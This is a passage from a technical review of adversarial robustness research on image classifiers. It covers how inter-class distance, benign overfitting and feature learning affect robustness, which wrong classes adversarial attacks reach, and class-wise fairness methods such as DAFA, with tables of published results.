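At p = 2 nothing changes. A larger p pushes every number towards 0 or 1, and a smaller p pulls it towards 0.5. For example, 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16.

Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, using PGD with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Accuracy after standard training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
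|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binary | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

The changes barely affected ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than doubled between p = 1 and p = 16. Some of these figures may be too high because PGD can overstate robustness. For binary MNIST, however, Ding and colleagues also used a training method that proves an upper limit on the error under any attack within the budget. That limit was 3% on the binary digits and 37.7% on the original ones.

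### Same distance, different robustness

Saturation moves images towards the corners of the pixel space and so pushes them apart. To see whether this explained the gains, Ding and colleagues measured the distance between classes in pixel space. For each image, they averaged the L2 distances to the nearest 10% of all images from other classes, rather than comparing class means. Within each class, they then averaged the smallest 10% of these values, which belong to the images closest to other classes. The mean over all classes is the dataset's inter-class distance. They chose L2 although the attacks used L∞, because the L∞ distance between two images is usually close to 1 and so hardly distinguishes one pair from another.

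Robust accuracy rose strongly with this distance across the altered datasets. This trend is expected from theory, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several results in which the lowest achievable error under attack falls as two classes move apart. In one exception, the original MNIST digits were a little more robust than slightly smoothed ones, despite having a smaller inter-class distance.

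Ding and colleagues then built clearer counterexamples. They reduced the contrast of the original and binary digits, pulling all pixel values towards 0.5 by the same factor, until their inter-class distance matched the 6.85 of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the original ones and 98.5% for the binary ones. The researchers concluded that inter-class distance cannot fully explain the variation.

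The binary digits probably have an advantage because their pixels are all still close to 0.1 or 0.9 after the loss of contrast. An attacker who can change each value by at most 0.3 cannot push any of them past 0.5, so a network that rounds each pixel recovers the original digit exactly. The grey edges of a smoothed digit lack this protection, and the L2 distance between images does not capture the difference.

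Ding and colleagues tested another explanation, that attackers are more limited when pixels are already at 0 or 1 because those pixels can change in only one direction. Letting the attack push pixels outside that range made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

### How a network can lose the separation

In 2020 experiments by Yang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training had a robust accuracy of zero, even though its training images would have allowed a classifier that withstands perturbations of up to 27/255. The researchers looked for the cause in how strongly the network amplifies changes to its input. Averaged over test images, the largest ratio of output change to input change they found was 426 for standard training and 8 for their smoothest network. The features themselves may also fail to keep the classes apart, which is the focus of a second line of work.

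Networks can fit every label in the training set, including the wrong ones, and still classify new images well, which is why researchers call such overfitting benign. *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) proves that fitting wrong labels leaves a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Suppose the images of a class form dense clusters of radius ρ. With enough training data, each cluster will contain at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits all the labels misclassifies that image, and every other image in the cluster is at most 2ρ away, so a perturbation of at most 2ρ is enough to cause an error.

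Their experiments supported this. As they added wrong labels to MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error under attack rose much faster than the ordinary test error. In a toy task made of noisy copies of one 0 and one 1, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's feature space. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, later proved a similar result for linear regression.

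Sanyal and colleagues found several wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they argued that removing them would not be enough, because networks also learn poor representations. Their example uses points in a plane, with blue discs centred at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and red discs centred at (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. Each disc has a radius of about 0.346. Neighbouring blue and red centres are 1 apart, so the gap between the discs is about 0.31.

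A straight line between the two diagonal rows classifies every point correctly, but it passes within 0.008 of the discs. A different classifier rounds both coordinates to whole numbers and predicts "blue" if their sum is even. Its boundary is shaped like a staircase and stays 0.154 away from every disc, which is half the gap, so no boundary can stay farther away. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.145 can push about 14% of the points across the straight line and none across the staircase.

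The straight-line classifier uses a single feature, a point's position across the diagonal. In that feature, the two classes are only 0.016 apart, about a twentieth of the gap between the discs. The feature never enlarges a distance, so its stretch is 1, and the small margin is entirely due to the classes being close in the feature. They are close because of the choice of feature, since the discs are well separated. The distance between the class means is a poor indicator of this closeness, because it falls only from 1 to 0.71.

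Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks on coloured blobs in a plane. The networks learned simpler boundaries than robustness required, and these passed much closer to the data than the boundary of a nearest-neighbour rule. To encourage richer features on real images, the researchers trained a network on the hundred detailed classes of CIFAR-100, then added up the logits within each broader group, such as all the kinds of fish. Under PGD attacks, this network made fewer errors about the broad groups than one trained directly on the broad labels, at every perturbation size they tried. They found the same result on a version of Restricted ImageNet with 60 detailed classes in 10 groups.

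Both networks in each comparison saw the same images, so the pixel distances were identical and the difference in robustness must have come from training. But Sanyal and colleagues did not measure how far apart the classes lay in feature space, so the detailed labels may have reduced how much the network stretches pixel distances rather than moved the classes farther apart.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes one way training can do this, for two-layer networks and classes made up of several clusters. Gradient descent, the usual training method, drives the weights of each hidden unit towards an average of several cluster centres, and the resulting network is easy to attack. If each cluster has its own label during training, and the distances between clusters stay the same, the network learns the clusters separately and reaches the best robustness the data allow, up to a constant factor.

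## Which wrong class an attack reaches

If closeness in feature space makes classes easier to confuse, attacked images should usually be misclassified as a nearby class. Most untargeted attacks on cat images should change the predicted label to "dog", and very few should change it to "truck".

### Turning each digit into every other

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tabulated how hard it was to turn each MNIST digit into each of the others. They attacked LeNet with a targeted method that changes a few pixels completely instead of changing all of them slightly. At each step, it computes how every pixel affects every class's score, then picks the two pixels that together do most to raise the target's score and lower the others, and sets both to full brightness. It stops when the network predicts the target or when 14.5%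 of the pixels have changed.

In one experiment, researchers tried to turn each of 30,000 handwritten digits into all nine other digits. About 97% of the attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Zeros, twos and eights were hard to turn into other digits, while ones, sevens and nines were easy. It was very hard to turn other digits into ones or sevens, and easy to turn them into zeros, eights or nines.

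So a 1 was easy to turn into something else, but other digits were hard to turn into a 1. The distance between two class means is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. The attack probably explains part of it, because it could only brighten pixels. Adding strokes turns a 1 into an 8 more readily than an 8 into a 1. A version of the attack that darkened pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

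Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For the hardest pairs, the attack needed more changes before the network stopped predicting the original digit. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for every pair. This suggests that the difficulty depended more on how firmly the network recognised the original digit than on how far away the target was, although it doesn't explain why ones and sevens were such hard targets.

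They defined the hardness of a pair as the area under a curve that plots the average share of pixels changed against the success rate. Measuring it means running thousands of attacks, so they looked for a way to predict it from the unmodified image. For an image and a target class, they defined

adversarial distance = 1 − (share of pixels where brightening favours the target)

If brightening helps at 196 of the 784 pixels, the adversarial distance is 0.75. Its averages for each pair of classes showed a pattern much like that of hardness. Adversarial distance describes how the network responds to small changes around one image, not how far apart two images or feature vectors are, so it has more in common with stretch than with inter-class distance.

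Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, measured the pairs again with an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change, and it succeeded every time. Using one representative image of each digit, they needed changes that ranged from 1.21 to 3.84 across the 90 pairs and averaged 2.28. They argued that similar classes are easier to turn into each other, so a horse should be easier to turn into a camel than into a lizard. But their results can't be used to test this, because they measured the similarity of two digits by the size of the perturbation itself.

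After retraining, the average change needed fell to 1.60 in the network whose filters moved two pixels at a time, and rose to 2.63 in the network trained with half of the input pixels randomly blanked. The digits were the same throughout, so pixel distances cannot account for the difference.

### Naming the likely targets in advance

In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which classes attacked images would end up in, using only distances. They called the space in which they measured these distances "feature space", but gave it one dimension for each input feature, which suggests that they measured distances between images rather than between internal activations.

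The comparison covered four measures, including the ordinary distance between class means and that distance multiplied by a factor that depends on the angle between the means. A third is the distance between class centres on a two-dimensional map of the data made with t-SNE, a standard visualisation method.

The fourth, nearest-neighbour hopping distance, links each image to its few nearest neighbours and counts the links needed to get from an image to another class, without using class means. If all of a cat image's nearest neighbours are cats, but one of those cats has a dog among its own neighbours, dogs are two hops away. If the first truck appears among that dog's neighbours, trucks are three hops away. Averaging these counts over all cat images gives the distance from the cat class to each other class. A hop can be long or short, so the count depends on how the images are arranged as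 well as on how far apart they are.

Pan and colleagues then mapped likely targets by linking one class to another if the hopping distance between them was no greater than a threshold. They called this threshold the forbidden distance and set it to the average hopping distance in the dataset. For each starting class, they assigned its neighbours probabilities that fall with distance. They added up the probabilities each class received from all starting classes and predicted that the classes with the highest totals would be the targets.

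The prediction was tested on four networks with FGSM, a single-step attack. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The last column gives the accuracy when four target classes are named in advance, which appears to be the share of successful attacks that ended in one of those four.

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy of the predicted targets |
|---|---|---|
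| MNIST, one hidden layer | 98% | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 89% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 82% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simplified ImageNet network | 72% | 94.4% |

A list of four of the ten classes would cover 40% of the errors by chance if errors were spread evenly across all classes. The CIFAR-10 results are far above that, but errors under attack may not be spread evenly. If a network labels most of the heavily perturbed images "frog", any list that includes frogs will do well, whether or not frogs are close to the other classes. The method also produces one list for all starting classes, so its accuracy cannot show whether cat images tend to be mislabelled as dogs while truck images are mislabelled as cars.

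The single-step attack is another weakness because it can overshoot. In one of their examples, a frog image was classified as a deer at a budget of 0.1 and as a frog again at 0.2. They tested budgets as large as 2.0, although a budget of 0.5 can turn any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 into a uniform grey.

Their theoretical argument is largely circular. One lemma states that an attack can only turn a class into one of its neighbours on the map, but the proof assumes that no attack can go beyond the forbidden distance. As evidence, they showed that the average number of hops under attack stayed below the threshold, but individual images could still have moved farther. Papernot and colleagues had already turned every MNIST digit into every other one.

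Pan and colleagues chose hopping distance because it gave the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the targets are. They argued that entropy falls when attacks end in close classes, because each term −P · log P shrinks as the probability P grows. But the term shrinks only once P exceeds about 0.37. Raising P from 1/9 to 0.3 increases it from 0.24 to 0.36.

Prediction was worst on MNIST, where the t-SNE map showed clearly separated classes and almost every class was a likely target. Closeness could still matter, because distance gives little help in predicting the target when classes are almost equally far apart, and none when their means are exactly equidistant. Predictions were much better on CIFAR-10, where the classes overlapped on the map. But the networks also differed in design and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

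### A thousand classes, many of them similar

With ten classes, four guesses cover a large part of the possibilities. ImageNet has a thousand classes, including 130 kinds of dog and other canines, so a correct guess by chance is much less likely.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started from 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They perturbed the photographs to fool one network and kept the 289,244 adversarial examples that also fooled another. For 71% of these, the second network's wrong answer was one of the four classes it had ranked just behind the correct one for the original photograph. If the errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, the share would have been 0.4%.

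This ranking uses logits, so it is closer to the feature margin than a pixel-space distance would be, though not identical to it.

Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how often an error stayed within a group of related classes. The last column below shows the share that would stay within the group if errors fell evenly across all the other classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected with evenly spread errors |
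|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Spiders and their relatives | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |

Canines have the highest share partly because there are so many canine classes. The share for spiders is about 65 times what an even spread of errors would give, while the share for canines is less than 7 times. All four groups support the prediction that attacks tend to end in similar classes.

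The evidence has two limits. The PGD attacks used a budget of 38/255, almost five times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, because smaller perturbations fool a second network less often. A perturbation made for one network is also probably less precise against another, so it may only just carry the image across the nearest boundary, whereas an attacker with full access to the network can aim for more distant classes.

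*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compares attacks that target the wrong label most similar to the correct one with attacks that target the least similar. For each attack, successful or not, it measures how far the final prediction lies from the correct class in the network's own similarity ranking. Attacks that targeted the least similar label moved predictions farther, by up to about a third of the full scale. The class an attack reaches therefore depends on the attacker's target as well as on the positions of the classes.

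This affects how much harm an untargeted test can reveal. Ozbulak and colleagues questioned whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count the same as misreading a road sign. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that untargeted attacks mostly cause errors within the same broad category, and proposes attacks designed to push images out of that category.

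### Animals and vehicles in robust networks

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared the wrong classes that attacks reached with the distances between class means in feature space, which none of the experiments above did. They used two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They grouped the ten classes into two superclasses, six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.

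Class means lay closer together within a superclass than across superclasses, and this grouping was stronger in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. Bai and colleagues then attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. In the adversarially trained network, untargeted attacks turned animals into other animals fairly easily, with cats and dogs a well-known example, but almost never turned vehicles into animals. The success rates followed the same pattern as the distances between class means.

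Here, classes that are closer in feature space also tend to be more exposed, at least in the adversarially trained network. The weaker pattern in the standard network is not strong evidence against this. Standard CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, and when the budget lets an attack reach almost any class, we can't tell from the result which class is nearest. PGD also keeps increasing the error after it crosses the first boundary, until it runs out of steps.

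Grouping cannot be used to compare the robustness of networks, because in the same results the adversarially trained network had more tightly grouped classes, relative to its largest distances, and was also far more robust. Grouping doesn't require hidden layers either, since a linear classifier showed it after adversarial training. That classifier's accuracy under attack was 20.8%, compared with 4.4% after standard training.

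Bai and colleagues then strengthened the grouping by adding a penalty during adversarial training that pulled the network's outputs for the classes in each superclass towards a common average. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 46.6% to 47.2% for the best version of the network and from 41.9% to 43.2% for the version at the end of training. Accuracy on unmodified images rose by about one percentage point. The rise in robust accuracy suggests that bringing similar classes together does not always make them more exposed. However, this is only indirect evidence about the effect of moving class means in feature space, because the penalty acted on outputs instead.

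### Classes defined by text

An ordinary classifier learns its classes during training, so changing the list of classes usually means changing the network. With CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, anyone can change the classes by typing different phrases. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors in the same space. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase with the most similar vector.

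Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, define a semantic margin for such a classifier. Let f be the image's vector, t the vector of the correct label and t′ the vector of a wrong label, all scaled to length 1. Then

semantic margin = f·t − (largest value of f·t′ over all wrong labels)

The classification is correct when the margin is positive. Adding a label can never increase the margin, since it only adds another label the image could be mistaken for. If the new label is very similar to the correct one, adding it may reduce the margin sharply.

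The semantic margin is a gap between logits, however, so we have to divide it by the distance between the two label vectors to get the feature margin. Suppose an image's vector coincides with its own label's vector, and the strongest rival's vector has a dot product of 0.5 with it. The label vectors are then 1 apart, and both margins are 0.5. For a more similar rival, with a dot product of 0.9, the semantic margin is 0.1, smaller by a factor of five. But the label vectors are only 0.45 apart, so the feature margin is 0.22, smaller by a factor of a little over two.

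Liu and colleagues describe attacked images as drifting towards "hard negatives", the wrong labels most easily confused with the right one. In their example, a dog moves towards "wolf". Part of this is true by definition, because the wrong label that CLIP predicts after an attack is always the one most similar to the attacked image, but that label need not have been close to the correct one before the attack.

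Their results also show that label similarity is far from the only influence. They attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD, using perturbations of at most 1/255. Robust accuracy was 0.74% on CIFAR-10 and 11.0% on STL-10, a photograph dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The network was the same and the labels were nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from the images. On Caltech101, which has about ten times as many classes, robust accuracy was even higher, 14.7%.

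*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to vary the labels while keeping the model fixed. It tests an adversarially trained version of CLIP on specific classes, such as "horse" and "zebra", and on superclasses, such as "equine". The results below are averages under AutoAttack. The last column shows accuracy on one set of labels when the perturbations were built against the other.

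| Labels used in the test | Unmodified images | Attack on the same labels | Attack on the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific classes | 52.6% | 37.6% | 46.6% |
| Superclasses | 61.8% | 47.2% | 55.3% |

Robust accuracy is almost ten percentage points higher on superclasses than on specific classes, but ordinary accuracy is also about nine points higher. The attack lowers accuracy by 15.0 points on specific classes and 14.6 on superclasses. Of the images the model classifies correctly without the attack, 71% are still classified correctly under attack with specific labels and 76% with superclasses. Merging similar classes therefore makes the model at most slightly more robust, and some of that gain may come from having fewer classes. A cleaner test would keep the number of labels the same and replace a dissimilar label with a similar one.

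The last column is better evidence that attacks move inputs into similar classes. Perturbations built against the specific labels lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on those labels but by only 6.5 points on superclasses. This suggests that more than half of the errors stayed within the correct superclass, as they did for most of the ImageNet groups.

Dong and colleagues also retrained the model to classify superclasses as well as specific classes. Robust accuracy rose from 47.2% to 55.4% on superclasses but only from 37.6% to 38.2% on specific classes, so making broad categories harder to confuse did little to protect the similar classes within them. The method in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead spreads apart the text vectors of individual labels, multiplying each vector's angle from the centre of the set by a common factor.

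Similarity is also weakly associated with success in attacks on current models that take images and text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on 12 such models, including GPT-5.5, in which the attacker tries to make one image pass for another. On all 12, the original and target images were more similar on average in successful attacks than in failed ones, as measured by CLIP. The differences were small, and the paper presents them as descriptive rather than causal. If every model was tested on the same image pairs, the 12 results are not independent. CLIP similarity also indicates only indirectly how close the images lay in the attacked models' own feature spaces.

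## Robust accuracy class by class on CIFAR-10

If attacks tend to push images into similar classes, a class with many similar neighbours should have more of its images misclassified than a class with few. CIFAR-10 has five animal classes besides cats, including dogs. Robust accuracy for the whole dataset hides such differences because it averages over all ten classes.

### How unequal the classes are

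In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured each class's robust accuracy in adversarially trained networks. They trained most of the networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES trains the network to classify unmodified images correctly and adds a penalty when an attack changes its output probabilities. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and they tested the networks with A³, an automated attack that adapts its starting points to the network.

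| Dataset and training | Unmodified images, all classes | Unmodified images, worst class | Under attack, all classes | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, wider network | 85.7% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, training on PGD examples | 84.7% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.3% | 16.8% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
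| STL-10, TRADES | 61.1% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 7.7% |

Cats have the lowest robust accuracy of any CIFAR-10 class, at 21.3%. The average is 49.8% over all ten classes and about 53% over the other nine. The worst class is 16 percentage points below the average on unmodified images and 28 points below under attack. Researchers call this widening gap the robust fairness problem. A stronger TRADES penalty does little to fix it. When Lee and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight from 3 to 6, average robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 49.8%, but the worst class gained only 0.2 points.

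Cats do badly under other training methods too. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard without running any attacks. For each image, they took the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class, and converted it into a lower bound on the L2 input margin. They averaged these bounds within each class. Cats had the lowest average in 13 of the 17 networks, and cars had the highest in 10.

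Shah and colleagues also found that more robust networks tend to have larger differences between their best and worst classes. This is partly a result of how the difference is calculated, as the highest class average minus the lowest. If all of a network's class averages are close to zero, the difference must be small.

In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) attacked robust networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and found that deer, not cats, had the fewest correct classifications. Cat was the most common wrong label for images of other animals and objects. In a targeted test with a budget of 2/255, it was also easier to make a network classify an image as a cat than as a deer.

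These results may be compatible. A network that predicts "cat" more readily will classify more cats correctly but also mistake more deer for cats. Which of two neighbouring classes does worse then depends partly on where training happens to put the boundary between them.

### Two explanations in one model

In 2021, Han Xu and colleagues attributed the gap to variation within each class. A class whose images vary widely is harder to learn because the network has to recognise all the variations. They showed in a simple model that an attack makes this disadvantage worse. Several later groups adopted this explanation. Lee and colleagues proposed instead that a class is hard when other classes lie close to it.

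Their theoretical model contains both factors. It has two equally common Gaussian classes, as in the earlier model of round classes, but with unequal spreads. In every coordinate, the harder class has mean η and standard deviation σ > 1, and the easier class has mean −αη and standard deviation 1, where α ≥ 1. Raising α moves the easier class farther from the harder one. The attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, and the classifier is the linear one that makes the fewest errors under this attack.

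In one dimension, a linear classifier is just a threshold. The attack moves each class a distance ε towards the other, so the best threshold is the one that best separates the shifted classes. It lies at a point between them where the two bell curves have equal height, because if one curve were higher there, moving the threshold slightly would remove more errors than it added. Solving for that point gives

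robust error of the harder class = Φ(−A·g + √((A/σ)²·g² + 2 ln σ / (σ² − 1)))

where A = 2σ/(σ² − 1), and g = (1 + α)η/2 − ε is half the distance between the shifted means. With d coordinates, A is √d times larger. Setting ε to zero gives the error without an attack.

When σ = 2, η = 2 and ε = 0.5, A is 4/3. With α = 1, the means are at 2 and −2, so g is 1.5. The expression inside Φ is −2 + 1.21 = −0.79, and the harder class has a robust error of about 21%. With α = 2, the easier class's mean moves to −4 and g rises to 2.5. The expression becomes −3.33 + 1.80 = −1.53, and the harder class's error falls to about 6% because the threshold moves from −0.08 to −1.57, farther from that class's mean.

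The same formulas give the errors of both classes, with the best threshold for each setting.

| | Easier class at −2 (α = 1) | Easier class at −4 (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder class, no attack | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Easier class, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Harder class, under attack | 21.5% | 6.3% |
| Easier class, under attack | 7.8% | 2.7% |

Lee and colleagues prove two theorems about this model. The first is that the harder class's error always falls as α rises, with or without an attack, and the second is that the difference between the two classes' errors also falls. In the example, the difference under attack drops from about 14 percentage points to 4. They add a corollary that, for classes that are far apart relative to their spread or that have many dimensions, the attack increases this difference less when the classes are more distant. In the example, the attack adds about 6 points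 at the shorter distance and 2 at the longer one.

These theorems do not show that distance matters more than spread. If we leave the easier class at −2 and reduce the harder class's spread from 2 to 1, both classes have a robust error of 6.7%. The harder class's error falls about as much as it did with the extra distance, and the gap between the classes disappears. Two classes are always equally far from each other, so in this model only unequal spread can give one a higher error than the other, and distance controls how much that matters. With three or more classes, distance can create a gap by itself, because one class may have closer neighbours than another.

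### Giving a class different neighbours

To test the distance account on photographs, Lee and colleagues trained one TRADES network on cats, birds, deer, dogs and horses, and another on cats, airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when grouped with other animals and the highest when grouped with vehicles.

The cat photographs were the same in both cases, so their variety cannot explain why cats went from worst to best. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the set of classes themselves. It also qualifies Shah and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from 17 networks, that a class's vulnerability is an intrinsic property of the data. If it is, the relevant data include the other classes as well as the cats.

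However, replacing the other animals with vehicles changed more than distance. Dogs and deer may be harder to classify than ships and trucks, regardless of the other classes. The two networks also learned different features. A network that only has to tell cats from vehicles can rely on coarse differences, which small pixel changes may affect less. In that case, cats would have benefited from a lower stretch as well as from more distant neighbours.

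A second experiment addresses the first of these problems. Lee and colleagues trained networks to distinguish birds from one other class, either deer, horses or trucks. They chose these three because networks tell any two of them apart with nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that they are about equally difficult. Deer were closest to birds and trucks were farthest in the feature space of a TRADES network trained on all ten classes.

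Accuracy on birds was higher when the other class in the pair was more distant. This held for standard networks on unmodified images and for adversarially trained networks under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The difference in accuracy between birds and the other class shrank with distance, as the second theorem predicts, and so did the additional difference caused by the attack. However, the experiment covered only three pairs, all of which included birds. The theorems also concern distances between inputs, whereas Lee and colleagues ordered the pairs by distance in feature space, so the experiment does not show whether closeness in pixels or in features was responsible.

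### Distance and spread across the ten classes

Lee and colleagues then compared all ten classes within TRADES networks. They scored each class by the average L2 distance from its mean feature vector to those of the other nine classes. They measured each class's spread by its variance, the average squared distance of its feature vectors from their mean.

Robust accuracy correlated significantly with average distance, and classes with closer neighbours tended to be less robust. It had no apparent correlation with variance. Lee and colleagues concluded that distance matters more than variance to how difficult a class is under attack.

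With only ten classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and one unusual class can change it a good deal. The classes are also not independent. Six are animals and four are vehicles, and Bai and colleagues found that the classes in each group lie close together in feature space. Anything else that distinguishes animals from vehicles, such as flexible bodies or varied backgrounds, could produce a similar correlation.

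The distances also come from the network whose errors they are supposed to explain. If a network has trouble telling cats from dogs, it will give many cats dog-like features, and this alone pulls the cat mean towards the dog mean. A short distance could therefore be a consequence of poor classification rather than its cause. The experiments with different neighbours are less open to this objection because the researchers chose the classes before measuring accuracy.

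The missing correlation counts against total feature variance as a predictor, but spread towards a boundary could still be important. Total variance adds up scatter in all 512 dimensions of the ResNet-18 feature space, while only scatter towards a boundary reduces the feature margin. Suppose two classes have the same total variance and each mean lies 4 from the nearest boundary. If the standard deviation in that direction is 3 for one class and 1 for the other, about 9% of the first class ends up on the wrong side and almost none of the second. Xu and colleagues' account also concerns how varied the data are, and a trained network may compress or exaggerate that variation in its features.

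Later work has not settled the question. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) supports the distance account. Its map of the CIFAR-10 classes places cats much closer to dogs, birds and deer than to cars and trucks. Under 20 steps of PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 confused similar classes more often than dissimilar ones. Lee and colleagues had already found that their own networks most often mistook attacked cats for similar animals such as dogs. This pattern explains which classes the misclassified cats are assigned to, but it doesn't show that classes with close neighbours are misclassified more often, because a class could have few errors even if all of them went to its neighbours.

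Medi and colleagues suggest that so many attacked images may be classified as cats because cat images vary so much. In their view, this variation leads the network to form a complicated region for the label, with boundaries close to almost any other image. Their experiments do not test this explanation. The distance between class means cannot explain the pattern alone, because it is the same in both directions.

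### Shifting weight between neighbours

Lee and colleagues based a training method on the distance account and called it DAFA, for "distance-aware fair adversarial training". DAFA helps the worst class by limiting how well the model learns that class's neighbours, whereas earlier methods mostly did so by limiting the easiest classes, which on CIFAR-10 are vehicles.

A small example shows why improving one class's accuracy should raise a neighbour's error less when that neighbour is close. Put three normally distributed classes on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and centre A at 0, B at 3 and C at −4. With boundaries halfway between neighbouring means, the error is 9.0% for A, 6.7% for B and 2.3% for C. Moving the A–B boundary 0.2 towards B lowers A's error by 2.2 percentage points and raises B's by 3.0. To lower A's error by the same amount, we would have to move the A–C boundary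 about 1.3 towards C, which would raise C's error to about 24%.

To decide which classes are neighbours, DAFA looks at the network's own mistakes. After 70 of 110 passes through the training data, it averages the probabilities that the network assigns to attacked images of each class. The average probability that cats receive for "cat" measures how well the network recognises them, and the average they receive for "dog" measures how similar dogs are. Every class starts with a weight of 1. For each pair, DAFA then moves some weight from the better-recognised class to the other:

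weight moved = λ × (probability that the harder class receives for the easier one) × (probability that the easier class receives for itself)

The constant λ sets the overall strength and is 1 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the model gives attacked cat images an average probability of 0.35 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.02 for "truck", and gives attacked dog images 0.45 for "dog" and attacked truck images 0.70 for "truck". The cat weight then rises by 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 from dogs and 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 from trucks, and the dog and truck weights fall by the same amounts.

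Each class's weight then multiplies the penalty for misclassifying its unmodified images, so mistakes on cats count for more. It also multiplies the class's perturbation budget during training, so with a weight of 1.1 the network would train on cats attacked with a budget of 8.8/255 instead of 8/255. The budget at test time stays the same for every class. Lee and colleagues prove, in a version of the Gaussian model with equal spreads, that training one class with a larger budget pushes the boundary away from that class's mean.

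The DAFA paper compares its method on CIFAR-10 with Xu and colleagues' FRL and two methods from 2023, CFA and WAT. CFA adapts the training attack to each class, and WAT adjusts the class weights based on the network's performance on a separate validation set.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, all classes | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| TRADES with FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% |
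| TRADES with CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| TRADES with WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| TRADES with DAFA, loss weights only | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| TRADES with DAFA, budgets only | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| TRADES with DAFA, both | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA raised the worst class's robust accuracy by about nine points, while lowering average robust accuracy by less than one point and accuracy on unmodified images by less than half a point. CFA's average robust accuracy was higher than DAFA's, partly because CFA averages the network's parameters over the course of training. When Lee and colleagues added a similar form of averaging to DAFA, its robust accuracy reached 50.6% overall and 30.0% for the worst class.

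The gains were smaller where the worst class started lower. Its robust accuracy rose from 1.3% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.7% to 10.7% on STL-10, where the average fell from 31.4% to 30.0%. DAFA was also only partly effective for networks trained solely on PGD examples. The loss weights raised their worst-class accuracy from 18.3% to 25.5%, but the larger budgets alone lowered it to 15.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that because this kind of training never includes unmodified images, the network can assign the region around the harder class's centre to another class.

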